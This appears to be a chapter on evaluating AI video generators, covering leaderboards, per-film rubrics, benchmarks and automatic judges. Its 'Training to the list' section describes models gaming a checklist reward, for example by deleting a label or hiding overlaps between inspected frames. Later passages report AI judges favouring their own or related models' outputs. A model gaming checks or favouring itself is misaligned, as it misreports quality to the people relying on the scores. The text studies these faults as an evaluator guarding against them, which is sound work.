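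If a model refuses part of the prompt set, Artificial Analysis bases the rating on the prompts it did complete and adds a note.

### Scores that can't be compared

Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a rating is meaningful only relative to others in the same ranking. Arena's page describes MiniMax H3, the best open model in its video ranking, as having 95% of the top score, since its rating is 1,456 and the leader's is 1,541. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would change no prediction, but H3 would then have 84% of the top score. Predictions depend on the difference between ratings, and the 85-point gap means H3 should win about 38% of its votes against the leader.

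A rating of 1000 means different things on different leaderboards. A video model rated 1000 by Artificial Analysis is level with Kling 3.0 Pro, while a voice rated 1000 by TTS Arena, which centres its ratings on 1500, is far below average. The size of a point can also differ. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, published both Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings for nine video models. Google's Veo 3 led OpenAI's Sora by 422 Bradley-Terry points but only 125 Elo points. On the usual scale, a 422-point lead would mean winning 92% of votes against Sora and about as many against the other models. Veo 3 won only about 60% of its comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry ratings must use a different scale.

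Two rankings can still agree on the gaps between models' scores. In Arena's December ranking, Veo 3.1 with audio had 1,364 points and Seedance 1.5 Pro had 1,257, a gap of 107. The gap in the first stage of the Human Creativity Benchmark was 103. That benchmark collected so few votes that the close match is partly luck, and its last stage put the two models in the opposite order.

Ratings also move when the voters change. On 12 January 2026, when people still voted through the chat app Discord, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) gave two OpenAI entries ratings of 1341 and 1321. On 27 January, it gave OpenAI's two entries 1370 and 1339. They were probably the same models. LMArena had warned that moving the voting to its website would bring new kinds of prompts and a wider range of languages, which might shift the scores. Other explanations, such as new rivals or chance, are possible, but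 a 29-point change in two weeks is larger than a reader would expect from the published error ranges.

Elo scores are also very sensitive to small changes in very high win rates. One entry on the block-building site VoxelBench won 97.6% of its votes. Against average opponents, that would put it about 644 points ahead. At 98.6%, the lead would be about 739 points, and at 96.6%, about 581. One percentage point changes the lead by only about seven Elo points near 50%, but can change it by 60 to 95 near 98%. A few careless votes could therefore move such an entry a long way.

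A model that wins every vote has no finite rating, because the formula divides by zero. Evaluators usually fix this by adding an imaginary half-win and half-loss to each pair of models. A model with 36 wins out of 36 would then lead by about 745 points, but that lead depends mostly on the size of the fix and the number of votes. It is more useful to report that the model won all 36 votes and to add stronger opponents.

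New models with few votes can also reach the top by luck. TTS Arena therefore ranks each voice by the bottom of its error range. A voice rated 1600 ± 80 would rank below one rated 1560 ± 20, because its range starts at 1520 and the other's starts at 1540.

### The 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena

A company can also improve its position by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. This became a public dispute in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed about two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They found that some companies could privately test several unreleased versions, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The company that runs Chatbot Arena also ranks video, image and website generation, so the dispute matters for creative tasks too.

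Every rating contains some luck. If a company submits ten identical copies of a model, some will get slightly too many votes and others too few, and the highest of the ten ratings will almost certainly be too high. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of results, and keeping only the highest one breaks that assumption.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One got 1052 points and the other 1069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In simulations, the gain from testing many versions was much larger, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

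LMArena rejected this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulation measured nothing about its site, because the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expected that gain to shrink as new votes came in. It also said the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the error ranges.

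A rough calculation supports the operators on how much luck can raise a rating. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of ten identical copies would on average be rated about 10 points too high, and the highest-rated of 50 about 14. A gain of 50 or 100 points therefore requires real differences between the versions.

The two sides disagree about whether that kind of gain is a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7*, from the operators' side, argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the best version on the site is also the best for users. But a company that tests 27 versions can find the one that suits the site's voters, while a rival that submits one version can't, so a strong model could rank below a weaker one.

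Llama 4 illustrates this concern, because Meta submitted a different version from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They added the public version and promised to update their rules.

Singh and colleagues also argued that the largest companies got far more of the site's data, which they could use for training. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, they trained a model on different mixtures of data and compared its answers with another model's on a test called ArenaHard. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no data from the site to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that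 a model would gain as much with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but access to the data may still help.

Part of the argument was about what counts as an open model. The operators criticised a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct share was 40.9%. The paper's final figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Together these make 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

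The paper also counted 205 models that had disappeared from the site without notice, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. Removing models can weaken a ranking because the models that remain may share fewer opponents. If two groups of models never face each other or a common opponent, Bradley-Terry can't put them on the same scale.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which felt that the site showed its models too rarely. The operators' interest is commercial, and Arena (2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million.

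The operators later changed several rules. Their May 2025 policy lets every company test multiple versions. If a company tests more than ten at once, the rating stays "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it if the old votes still count. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a rating that was 14 points too high would still be about 8 points too high. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the effect.

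The policy also promised a public list of retired models and the release of all the votes behind the public ranking. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised to release only a fraction of its data, but the ranking software was open and the company had logged every change of method since July 2025. Neither document requires companies to publish how many versions they tested, which readers would need to know to judge how much selection affected a rating.

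## Breaking quality into requirements that can be checked

Veo 3.1's rating of 1059 for first-stage product videos shows that judges preferred it to its rivals, but not why. Its lighting may have been better, or the other models may have drawn the product wrongly. Anyone choosing or repairing a model needs to know the reason. Evaluators therefore split "which is better?" into many smaller questions, some of which have right answers.

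### Whether the clip shows the dance

The Markup's dance test shows how much one factual question can settle. Reporters at The Markup and its parent newsroom, CalMatters, wrote prompts for nine dances, including the Macarena, the chicken dance and a folklórico dance from Jalisco, Mexico. They ran each prompt once on OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3.

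A reviewer answered six yes-or-no questions about each of the 36 clips, with help from a second reviewer when needed. The questions covered whether the main person danced at all, danced the requested dance, kept the same appearance, and moved in ways a human body can, and whether the setting and the camera matched the prompt. Dancers checked the clips of cultural dances they knew, and the reporters compared the pop dances with videos on YouTube.

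Somebody danced in 35 of the 36 clips, but no clip showed the requested dance. The other clip, from Kling, showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. In 11 clips, the person's body or clothes changed or the movement was impossible, such as a head turning separately from its body.

The choreographer Emma Andre called Veo 3.1's clip of a modern dance technique "staggeringly lifelike", although it didn't show the movement in the prompt. The reporters asked about realism and accuracy separately, whereas a vote between two clips would have combined them into one verdict.

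Even factual questions need judges who know the subject. In The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), the folklórico teacher Nadia Arambula found no proper footwork, posture or skirt movement in the clips of her dance style. But she had to stop to notice glitches such as a piece of a dress vanishing, and thought she might miss them while scrolling through social media.

The test doesn't rank the models, because all four scored zero on the requested dance. With only nine clips per model, a model that got a dance right a quarter of the time would still fail all nine about one time in 13. The reporters also used ChatGPT to fit the prompts to OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, which may have disadvantaged the other models.

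An evaluator can further split a broad question such as "does the person move realistically?" *HumanScore*, a benchmark of 13 video models, divides it into six measurements, including one that detects extra limbs. Its results show a consistent gap between how plausible the movement looks and how well it follows body mechanics.

### Writing a rubric for one film

Suppose the prompt is: "Make a 40-second film with no dialogue. A lighthouse keeper wakes to find the lamp out. He climbs the stairs and relights it, and a fishing boat turns away from the rocks. End on the title KEEP THE LIGHT. The film should feel lonely and then hopeful."

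The evaluator goes through the prompt sentence by sentence and lists each demand separately. "He climbs the stairs and relights it" contains two demands, because a film can show the climb and leave the lamp dark. The evaluator then writes a pass condition and a fail condition for each demand. A film passes the check on the boat if the boat heads for the rocks and turns away after the lamp comes on. It fails if the boat never heads for the rocks, or if a cut hides the turn.

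Diao and colleagues write their checks this way, and each check also quotes the sentence of the prompt that it enforces and names the part of the film where a judge should look. The film has to show an event, not just claim that it happened. In a film about a machine that adds numbers with marbles, for example, the marbles have to produce the total through visible contact, so showing the right total on the screen isn't enough.

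| Demand | Check | Who or what can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | The film lasts between 38 and 42 seconds | A program |
| No dialogue | Nobody speaks on the soundtrack | A program that detects speech |
| Title | KEEP THE LIGHT appears in the last shot, spelt correctly | A program that reads text, or any viewer |
| Order of events | Dark lamp, climb, lit lamp, turning boat | A viewer or an AI judge who notes the times |
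| Continuity | The keeper has the same face, beard and coat throughout | A careful viewer |
| Clean picture | The title is readable, and no hand melts | Almost any viewer |
| Lonely, then hopeful | No check | Viewers who compare two films |

Length, speech, spelling and order are matters of fact, but the evaluator still decides how strictly to judge them. For example, the prompt doesn't specify whether 42 seconds meets a 40-second requirement.

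Almost everyone who orders a film expects continuity and a clean picture, even though the prompt doesn't mention them. Eldesokey and colleagues found that judges agree closely about visible flaws when they mark them on the picture.

The mood remains a matter of taste. An evaluator could check that the colours get warmer after the keeper relights the lamp, but a film can become hopeful without warm colours, and the check would wrongly penalize it. It's better to ask viewers which of two films moves from loneliness to hope more convincingly, and to report their answers separately from the checks.

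Diao and colleagues found that the most common defect in their own rubrics was demanding more than the prompt did. To find such defects, they had an AI model review each rubric against its prompt and a person verify each finding, and they repeated this until no confirmed defect remained. An evaluator can also test a rubric on an unusual film that follows the prompt, such as the lighthouse story told in clay animation from the fisherman's point of view. Any check that fails the film for those choices is faulty.

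A judge that sees only sampled frames can't time events exactly, so the rubric needs a rule for uncertain cases. Suppose the title has to stay on screen for at least two seconds and the judge gets a frame every half-second. If the title is in five frames in a row, it lasted at least two seconds and passes. If it is in four, it lasted between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and the judge should answer "unknown". If it is in two, it lasted less than 1.5 seconds and fails.

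The evaluator also decides which checks are essential before seeing any films, so that nobody can label checks as essential because a favourite model passes them. Relighting the lamp is surely essential here. Diao and colleagues labelled 86% of their checks "core", so the label does little to distinguish important checks from minor ones.

### Sixteen scores instead of one

Researchers used to sum up a video model in one number, such as the Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated clips differ statistically from real ones. Huang, He and colleagues (2023) argued against this in *VBench* because a single number hides what a model is good and bad at, and because people want different things from a video. One user may hate flicker, while another cares only that the clip matches the prompt.

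VBench, a benchmark for video generation models, splits quality into 16 dimensions. Seven describe the video on its own, such as whether the subject keeps its appearance, whether movement is smooth and whether frames look attractive. The other nine measure how well the video matches the prompt, including its objects, colours, positions and style. Each dimension has its own scoring program and about 100 prompts chosen to be hard on that dimension. For subject consistency, every prompt includes something that moves, such as an animal or a vehicle, because a moving subject is more likely to change shape.

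Because a still video does well on consistency, Huang and colleagues included a separate score for the amount of motion.

They also compared the scores on each dimension with people's judgments. For each prompt, four models made five sets of videos, with one video from each model in a set. Annotators compared every pair within a set on that dimension alone, making 30 comparisons per prompt and about 3,000 per dimension. The scores correlated highly with people's preferences on each dimension, but this doesn't show which dimensions matter most when someone judges the whole video.

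By 2025, the best models scored near the maximum on some of VBench's dimensions. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *VBench-2.0* that the original benchmark mostly measured whether a video looked convincing, but that such a video can still break the laws of physics. Their 18 new dimensions cover human bodies, physics, common sense, creativity and control over what happens.

Some tests of generated video use a set of small questions. If the prompt describes a river that turns from blue to brown, an AI judge checks whether the river is mostly blue at first, whether it is mostly brown at the end and whether the colour changes. Overlapping questions make an accidental pass less likely. For a story in four acts, one AI model describes the video in words and another compares the description with the prompt. Video models struggled with such stories, and even with simple changes to an object.

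Two measures of creativity are how much 20 videos from the same prompt differ in style and content, and whether a model can show unusual combinations, such as a mixture of two species. Both are reasonable, but neither measures whether a video is emotionally moving or funny.

Diao and colleagues point out that suites like VBench score short, mostly silent clips. Each prompt also focuses on one ability, so a model can do well on colour, motion and story prompts and still fail to make one film that gets all three right. Most real requests require all three together.

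### A separate rubric for every film

*VibeVideoBench* is closer to a real commission, because each film has its own rubric. The rubrics contain almost 13,000 checks in all. Programs first check properties of the file such as its length, resolution and frame rate, and whether it has sound when the task requires it. Three panels of AI judges then mark every check as passed, failed, unknown or not applicable, and give the moment in the film that supports the verdict. Two panels judge the film with its sound. The third sends visual checks to one model and sound checks to another, because many AI judges can't process audio.

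The judges also score each film from 1 to 5 on picture quality, beauty, logic, timing and sound. Each film has its own descriptions of a 1, a 3 and a 5. For the Super Mario film, a 1 for timing means viewers can hardly follow the key events, and a 5 means every important change is clear.

The table shows the results for the nine systems. The rating comes from people's blind comparisons of finished films. The second column counts undelivered films as failures, and the other columns exclude them.

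| System | Checks passed | Films with no failed core check | Quality (1 to 5) | Rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.1% | 74.5% | 4.13 | 1242 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 4.07 | 1203 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.9% | 67.0% | 4.00 | 1121 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.5% | 55.2% | 3.99 | 1081 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.1% | 57.6% | 3.96 | 1022 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.1% | 46.3% | 3.86 | 997 |
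| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.3% | 33.5% | 3.74 | 905 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 39.0% | 3.74 | 705 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.5% | 26.6% | 3.47 | 723 |

Opus passed 97.3% of its checks, but about a quarter of its films failed at least one core requirement. Its failures were concentrated in a minority of films, since 73.6% of its films had no failed check of any kind. If each of 54 checks had failed independently 2.7% of the time, only about 23% of films would have passed them all (0.973⁵⁴).

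The quality scores and people's ratings put the systems in the same order, except that the last two are swapped. But the human study is small, with win rates and error ranges that are consistent with about 50 decisive votes per system. That is too few to tell whether people prefer Astra or Opus, and DeepSeek could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

Single films are much harder to judge. The judges' agreement with people on pairs of films was 73% overall, but it was 63% when their scores for the two films differed by less than 0.2 and 86% when they differed by at least 0.5. Small score gaps between single films are therefore too unreliable to use.

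Diao and colleagues also damaged finished films to test what one of the panels could detect. It detected every black, blurred, frozen or mirrored picture and every soundtrack from the wrong film, but it detected a silent stretch in only seven of 15 films. When the researchers delayed the sound by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, the panel never mentioned the delay and often praised the synchronisation. The rubrics therefore don't set an exact limit on how far sound and picture can drift apart, since no judge could enforce it.

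### Named objects in the right place

Most of the checks in *FrontierVideo* need no judge. In 80 of its 100 tasks, an agent gets a reference video and six hours to rebuild it in code. These tasks are split equally among recreating graphics, arranging supplied pictures, coordinating moving objects and filming a 3D scene. In the other 20, the agent turns a written screenplay into a film and makes its own design choices.

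The developers name each object that counts in a reference video, such as a title or a camera, and the agent attaches the same name to its own version. A program then runs both projects and reads the position, appearance and movement of each object over time, so agents can write very different code and earn the same credit. In the developers' example, a logo appears at the upper left after two seconds, then moves right and fades out by the third. Its shape, starting position, timing and movement get separate checks.

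Small errors earn partial credit. If e is the error, a is the largest error that earns full credit, and b is the smallest that earns none, then for errors between a and b:

credit = 100 × (b − e) / (b − a)

If a position check has a = 0 and b = 24 pixels, a logo that is 12 pixels off earns 50. The task score is a weighted average of these credits. A requirement normally has a weight of 1, which rises to 2 if it is central to the video or hard to produce, and to 3 if it is both. If an object is missing, all its checks score zero and stay in the average, so an agent gains nothing by leaving out a difficult object.

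The screenplay films have no reference to compare with, so Gemini 4 Argon watches clips of them and answers 1,867 yes-or-no questions for each system. One film shows a cat and a coffee drinker in 13 art styles. One question about its last shot is whether the drinker pets the cat between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.9 out of 100, GPT-6.1 Sol 51.4 and GLM 5.3 38.7. Four other systems scored between 26.8 and 29.8, and none of the seven scored above 26.4 for coordinated motion. The separate checks show why systems lost points. When filming a 3D scene, the five weaker systems scored 44 to 49 for how the camera moved but 1.2 or less for its position and direction, because they roughly copied the movement but pointed the camera at the wrong things.

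Nobody has yet compared these scores with people's judgements. The developers plan one study of whether experts agree with Gemini's yes-or-no answers, and another in which people rate how well each film works as a whole. For now, nobody knows how much the AI judge's errors affect the screenplay scores. The lack of human judges is less serious for the rebuilt videos, because they have a right answer. But the developers chose the error limits themselves, and note that these aren't estimates of what viewers can see. Viewers might not notice a logo that is 12 pixels out of place.

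### Objective and subjective scores together

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,104 tasks for *Code2Video-Compass*, many of them derived from professional and amateur videos. A model gets a written request, sometimes with a picture or clip that has to appear in the video, and writes the code for the video in a single attempt without seeing the result. Eighteen models tried the same 1,054 tasks.

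Twelve of the 17 scores are objective measures, such as whether the code runs, how clear the picture is and how closely the film matches a reference clip. The other five come from an AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It answers up to 16 yes-or-no questions about the request and rates the film from 1 to 5 for coherence, design, motion and how well it holds a viewer's interest.

The two kinds of score can disagree. Chen and colleagues also gave 60 tasks to ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, which generates pixels directly. Seedance beat Claude Opus 5.5 on picture clarity, attractiveness and how well short stretches matched the text. But it met 79.5% of the listed requirements, compared with 94.6% for Opus, and its average rating from the judge was 3.22, compared with 4.01. The tasks include many charts, logos and app screens, which are well suited to being made with code. A user who wants a striking shot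 and one who needs a correct chart could reasonably choose different models.

Opus also ranked first among the 18 models on 14 of the 15 scores used for the overall ranking. Much of that lead comes from reliability, because a film that fails to render gets zero on all 15. This is clearest for smoothness, where every model's finished films scored about 0.99, so the smoothness ranking almost exactly matches how often each model's code ran.

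Dividing a model's score by its success rate removes this effect. GPT-6 Astra's code ran on 86.2% of tasks and Opus's on 95.8%. Among films that rendered, Astra met about 98% of the listed requirements and Opus 96%, and the judge's ratings averaged 4.19 for Astra and 4.04 for Opus. So Opus is the better choice for someone who can't retry failed code, and Astra may be better for someone who can. The comparison slightly favours Astra if its code failed mostly on the harder tasks.

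To check the AI judge, three people scored 200 of the films. Their average scores correlated with the judge's at 0.80 for meeting requirements and 0.78 for overall quality. That is good agreement for single films, but the films came from only six models. Two of the models being compared belong to the judge's family, and one of those two is the judge itself.

### Who chooses the weights

A fair objection to an overall score is that it needs a weight for every requirement, and no experiment can show that a misspelt title matters exactly twice as much as a film that is too short. The weights can have a large effect. *FrontierVideo* tested a perfect copy of a film about Apollo 11, altered so that everything in the main view looked half as big. Any viewer would notice the change, and the score for framing fell to 21.94, but the total score fell only from 100 to 95.46.

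GPT-5.6 Sol may be a natural example of the same problem. Diao and colleagues' judges gave its films almost the same quality score as GLM-5.3-Flash's, but people rated Sol's films 200 points lower, enough to lose about three votes in four. The judges marked Sol down mainly for sound, and many of its films had none. Because sound is one of five qualities in the average, a silent film can lose at most a fifth of the marks for its silence, even though a viewer may find that it spoils the whole film.

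One way to avoid weights is to count only the films that fail no core check. This works best when the checks have definite answers, because one mistaken verdict can fail a whole film. In *VibeVideoBench*, the three panels found no failed core check in 83.7%, 93.3% and 51.9% of Opus's films.

Another reply is to recalculate the ranking with different weights and report whether it changes. In *FrontierVideo*, Opus beats GPT-6.1 Sol in four of the five categories, and Sol leads by 1.8 points in the fifth, 3D camerawork. Since Opus's smallest lead is 3.6 points, Sol can only take first place from Opus if camerawork counts for more than two-thirds of the total, which is more than any sensible weighting would give it.

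The lower rankings are less certain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third on the screenplay films and sixth on the rebuilt videos, so its overall rank depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights.

### Films that pass and are dull

A lighthouse film could last exactly 40 seconds, show every event in order, spell the title correctly and still be boring. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics mainly measure whether a film follows its instructions, and that they measure creativity only partly, through the score for beauty.

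Rubric scores don't show whether a film is good, either. The judges' scores averaged 3.81 on pairs where people chose "both bad" and 3.83 on pairs where people had a clear preference. People were apparently reacting to something the scores didn't reflect.

Systems that follow instructions better also tend to get higher ratings from people. In *VibeVideoBench*, the share of checks a system passed had a rank correlation of 0.92 with its human rating. But a strong system tends to be better at everything, so this correlation doesn't show that passing one more check makes a particular film more enjoyable.

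For some films, an evaluator can directly test whether the film achieves its purpose. Diao and colleagues wrote 404 multiple-choice questions about the 34 lessons and research papers in their benchmark. An AI model watched each film and answered the questions. Because the model might already know the subject, it had to cite a moment in the film that supported each answer. The resulting ranking of systems correlated at 0.93 with the judges' quality scores. The quiz shows that the material is in the film, but finding out whether a bored student would learn it requires testing students.

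No such quiz exists for stories, so it makes sense to use the rubric as a filter and then ask people to compare the films that pass. This fits the finding by Hopkins and colleagues that low usability marks from professionals nearly always ruled out a high ranking. People then spend their time on differences that no checklist can settle.

### Training to the list

Developers can also train models to pass a published checklist. *See Before You Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with animated lessons. A program finds objects that overlap or run off the screen, and the model earns a reward during training for repairs that remove the fault.

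Such training can be legitimate, since readable labels do make a lesson better. But the model may learn to pass the checks without improving the lesson. For example, it could stop two labels from overlapping by deleting one, or by moving the overlap to a moment between the frames that the program inspects. Li and colleagues guard against this by fixing which objects have to appear, and when, before the model attempts a repair, so a model that deletes a label loses the reward.

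This protection covers only faults that someone anticipated. In an early version of one *FrontierVideo* task, a project in which no objects moved scored 99.37 because the camera moved correctly. The developers now test their checks on blank and frozen films before using them. Training a system on scores from a judge that can't detect late sound would do little to correct that fault.

Secrecy also makes a checklist harder to train for. *FrontierVideo* keeps 80 of its 100 tasks private, along with all its weights and error limits. A separate rubric for each film is harder to train for than a fixed list of 16 dimensions, because the next film will have different requirements. Evaluators can look for signs that a model was trained to the checklist by collecting a few hundred blind votes alongside each new set of scores. If a model's checklist scores rise from one version to the next but people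 don't prefer the newer films, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checklist without making better films.

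## Testing automatic judges against people

Most of the checklists and rankings described so far depend on an automatic judge at some point, because few teams can afford to pay people to watch a hundred hours of film for every new model. The judge is useful only if its verdicts match the ones people would give, and an evaluator can measure this agreement before relying on the judge.

### How an automatic judge reaches a score

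Three kinds of automatic judge are in common use. Similarity measures compare an output with a reference picture or with the prompt. A neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the two short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. *3DCodeBench* renders each model's 3D object from four sides and compares the pictures with the same four views of a reference object. Some encoders also turn text into lists, so a program can compare a picture with its prompt when there is no reference. These measures take little compute and give the same score every time. But they measure resemblance, and a film can resemble its prompt without showing what the prompt asked for.

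Developers train a preference model for pictures on pairs that people have compared, until the difference between its two scores predicts which picture people chose. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, HPSv2.1, to judge AI-made pictures. The formula is the same as in Bradley-Terry, except that each picture has its own strength, instead of each AI model. The trained preference model can then score any new picture, but its scores reflect the taste of the people who voted and the kinds of picture they voted on.

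Vision-language models are the most flexible automatic judges because they follow written instructions, so the evaluator can change the question without further training. The evaluator sends the outputs, or frames from them, with a question, and the model returns a score, a choice, or a yes or no.

But the way a judge is asked affects its answer. Chang and colleagues found that rating one picture at a time from 1 to 10 was too coarse to separate close candidates. When the judge saw all the candidates at once, an irrelevant picture could change its choice. Qwen3-VL-32B chose picture A from a set of three, but switched to picture B when the researchers added a fourth picture, which was made for a different prompt and which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10.

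Researchers tested five automatic judges by adding 50 worse pictures to each set, one at a time, and checking whether the winner depended on which picture they had added. As a control, they added 50 near-identical copies of a single worse picture. The share of sets in which the winner changed was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with the varied pictures than with the copies. Showing a judge only two outputs at a time is therefore safer.

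### Measuring agreement

To test a judge, an evaluator collects human verdicts on a sample of outputs. The sample should cover every model in the ranking and every kind of output, and people should answer the same question as the judge. An agreement rate near 75% is uncertain by about 12 points either way with 50 pairs, and by about four with 400.

The evaluator then counts how often the judge and the people give the same verdict on the same pair. For a choice between two outputs, guessing gives 50%. For a yes-or-no question, the baseline can be much higher, as with the judge that never reported a hole in a fox. If people accept 90 films out of 100 and a judge accepts all 100, they agree 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, like the MCC, corrects for this:

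κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, the rate expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, is also 90% here, so κ is 0. The evaluator should also report how often the judge rejects good outputs and how often it accepts bad ones.

An automatic judge should be compared with how often people agree with each other, so several people need to judge each output. *3D-DefectBench* compares one person's labels with the majority of the others, which shows how well a single careful person would do as the judge. People sometimes agree surprisingly little. For example, experts who rejudged pairs of websites often disagreed with the original voters.

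### Swapping the order

Judges that compare two outputs often favour one because of its position. Chang and colleagues had a judge compare sets of eight pictures in pairs, showing it each pair in only one order. The judge favoured whichever picture came first, and shuffling the pictures changed its overall choice in 48.4% of the sets. An evaluator who always put the same model first would give it an unfair advantage.

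The order of the outputs also affects models trained to compare pairs. *AesRM* (2026), which trains a video judge on expert preferences, tested UniRM, a general preference model. When the videos swapped places, UniRM changed its choice on 29.89% of pairs in one set and 10.44% in another. Training can reduce this bias. When *VisionQ* (2026) moved the outputs in a comparison by one position, its trained judge followed the correct output to its new place on 58% of questions, compared with 37% for the model it started from.

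Evaluators can correct for a judge's position bias by asking every question twice, with the outputs swapped. They can then throw out verdicts that change or count them as ties. Chang and colleagues instead add up the judge's confidence in both orders. Suppose a judge favours picture A by 0.5 on some scale, and favours whichever picture comes first by 1. Its measured preference for A is 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when A comes second. The sum is 1, twice the real preference, because the advantage of coming first cancels out.

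An automatic judge picked the best of nine pictures, and its picks were checked against people's ratings. Comparing every pair in both orders achieved 38.0% of the greatest possible improvement, compared with 30.7% when the judge saw each pair in one order and 27.6% when it saw all nine pictures at once. Using both orders takes 72 questions for nine pictures instead of 36.

### Favouring relatives

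A judge may also favour outputs from its own company's models. Counting how often it picks them isn't enough to show bias, because they may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 language models on pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored as almost equal. Eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed almost no bias.

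Judges that can read pictures may be more consistent, but they can also be biased. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models write captions for 4,500 pictures and then score the captions. After adjusting for how generously each model scored and how well it wrote, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some models in the LLaVA family also favoured captions from related models. Combining the scores of several judges reduced the bias.

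Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' bias toward their own writing in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. This is probably because language models tend to give higher scores to text they would be likely to write themselves, so a judge can favour its own style without recognising it. The evidence is still mixed, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges preferred AI-written text in general but detected no additional preference for their own.

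All these studies judged text, so they are weak evidence about films or 3D objects. An evaluator can test for favouritism directly by using people's scores as a reference, as *Play Favorites* (2025) did for written answers. Suppose a judge rates films from its own model family 0.4 points above the others, and people rate them only 0.1 points above. The extra 0.3 might come from favouritism or from a style that every automatic judge overrates. If a judge from another company gives those films the same extra 0.3, the family connection probably isn't the cause.

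### CodingVBench

A judge that works well on one kind of output can fail on another. VBench's developers checked its scores against people's judgements of clips that models had generated as pixels. Coding agents now answer the same prompts by writing programs that draw every frame, and the results often look like cartoons or diagrams. *CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VBench's scores still work on these videos.

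One study tested automatic judges on films made from 120 VBench prompts. For each prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each made a film by writing code, and MiniMax H3 made one by generating pixels. Three people watched every film in full and marked whether it showed everything in the prompt. VBench's scores matched the majority verdict on 71.6% of the films. A rule that accepted every film would have matched on 88.6%, because people accepted most of them. Two vision-language models that saw eight frames from each film matched more often, GPT-6.1 Sol on 92.7% of the films and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 93.9%.

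VBench rejected 26.1% of the coded films that people accepted and accepted 75.0% of the H3 films that people rejected. On the prompt "baby waking up", for example, it gave an action score of zero to the coded film, in which the baby woke and stretched, and a score of one to the H3 film, in which the baby stayed asleep.

These errors probably arise because the scoring programs learn which appearances usually go with an action. This works on ordinary footage, where a scene that looks like someone arranging flowers usually does show that. But a simple drawing can show flowers being arranged without looking like ordinary footage, and a weak AI video can look right even though no flowers are arranged.

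People judged 95.8% of films by the coding model Astra and 96.6% of those by Opus, another coding model, to be complete, but VBench accepted 87.5% of Astra's and 59.2% of Opus's. Opus used minimal shapes in 46.7% of its films, compared with 29.2% for Astra.

The gap is probably smaller in general than in this sample. Zhu and colleagues chose 40 of the prompts because VBench had rejected a coded film and accepted H3's. VBench rejected only 15 of Astra's films in total, so at least 25 of those 40 rejected films must have been Opus's. But Opus had supplied only 26 films when the researchers chose the prompts, so VBench had already rejected nearly all of them. On the other 94 prompts, VBench accepted about 75% of Opus's films and 84% of Astra's. The 71.6% would probably also be higher on a random set of prompts.

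Other evidence against VBench's scores doesn't depend on this selection. The researchers applied the same idea as the damaged videos in *SLVMEval*, editing the code of 50 completed films so that each broke one requirement. In ten films a moving object no longer touched its target, and in ten others left and right were swapped. VBench gave each of these 20 films the same score as its original. Its rule for positions compares only the sizes of the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, so a mirrored film gets the same score.

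Sol scored the original above the damaged film in all 50 pairs and Sonnet in 46, although Sonnet had matched people's verdicts slightly more often. Each kind of damage had only ten pairs, so even a judge that got all ten right could have a true success rate of 72%.

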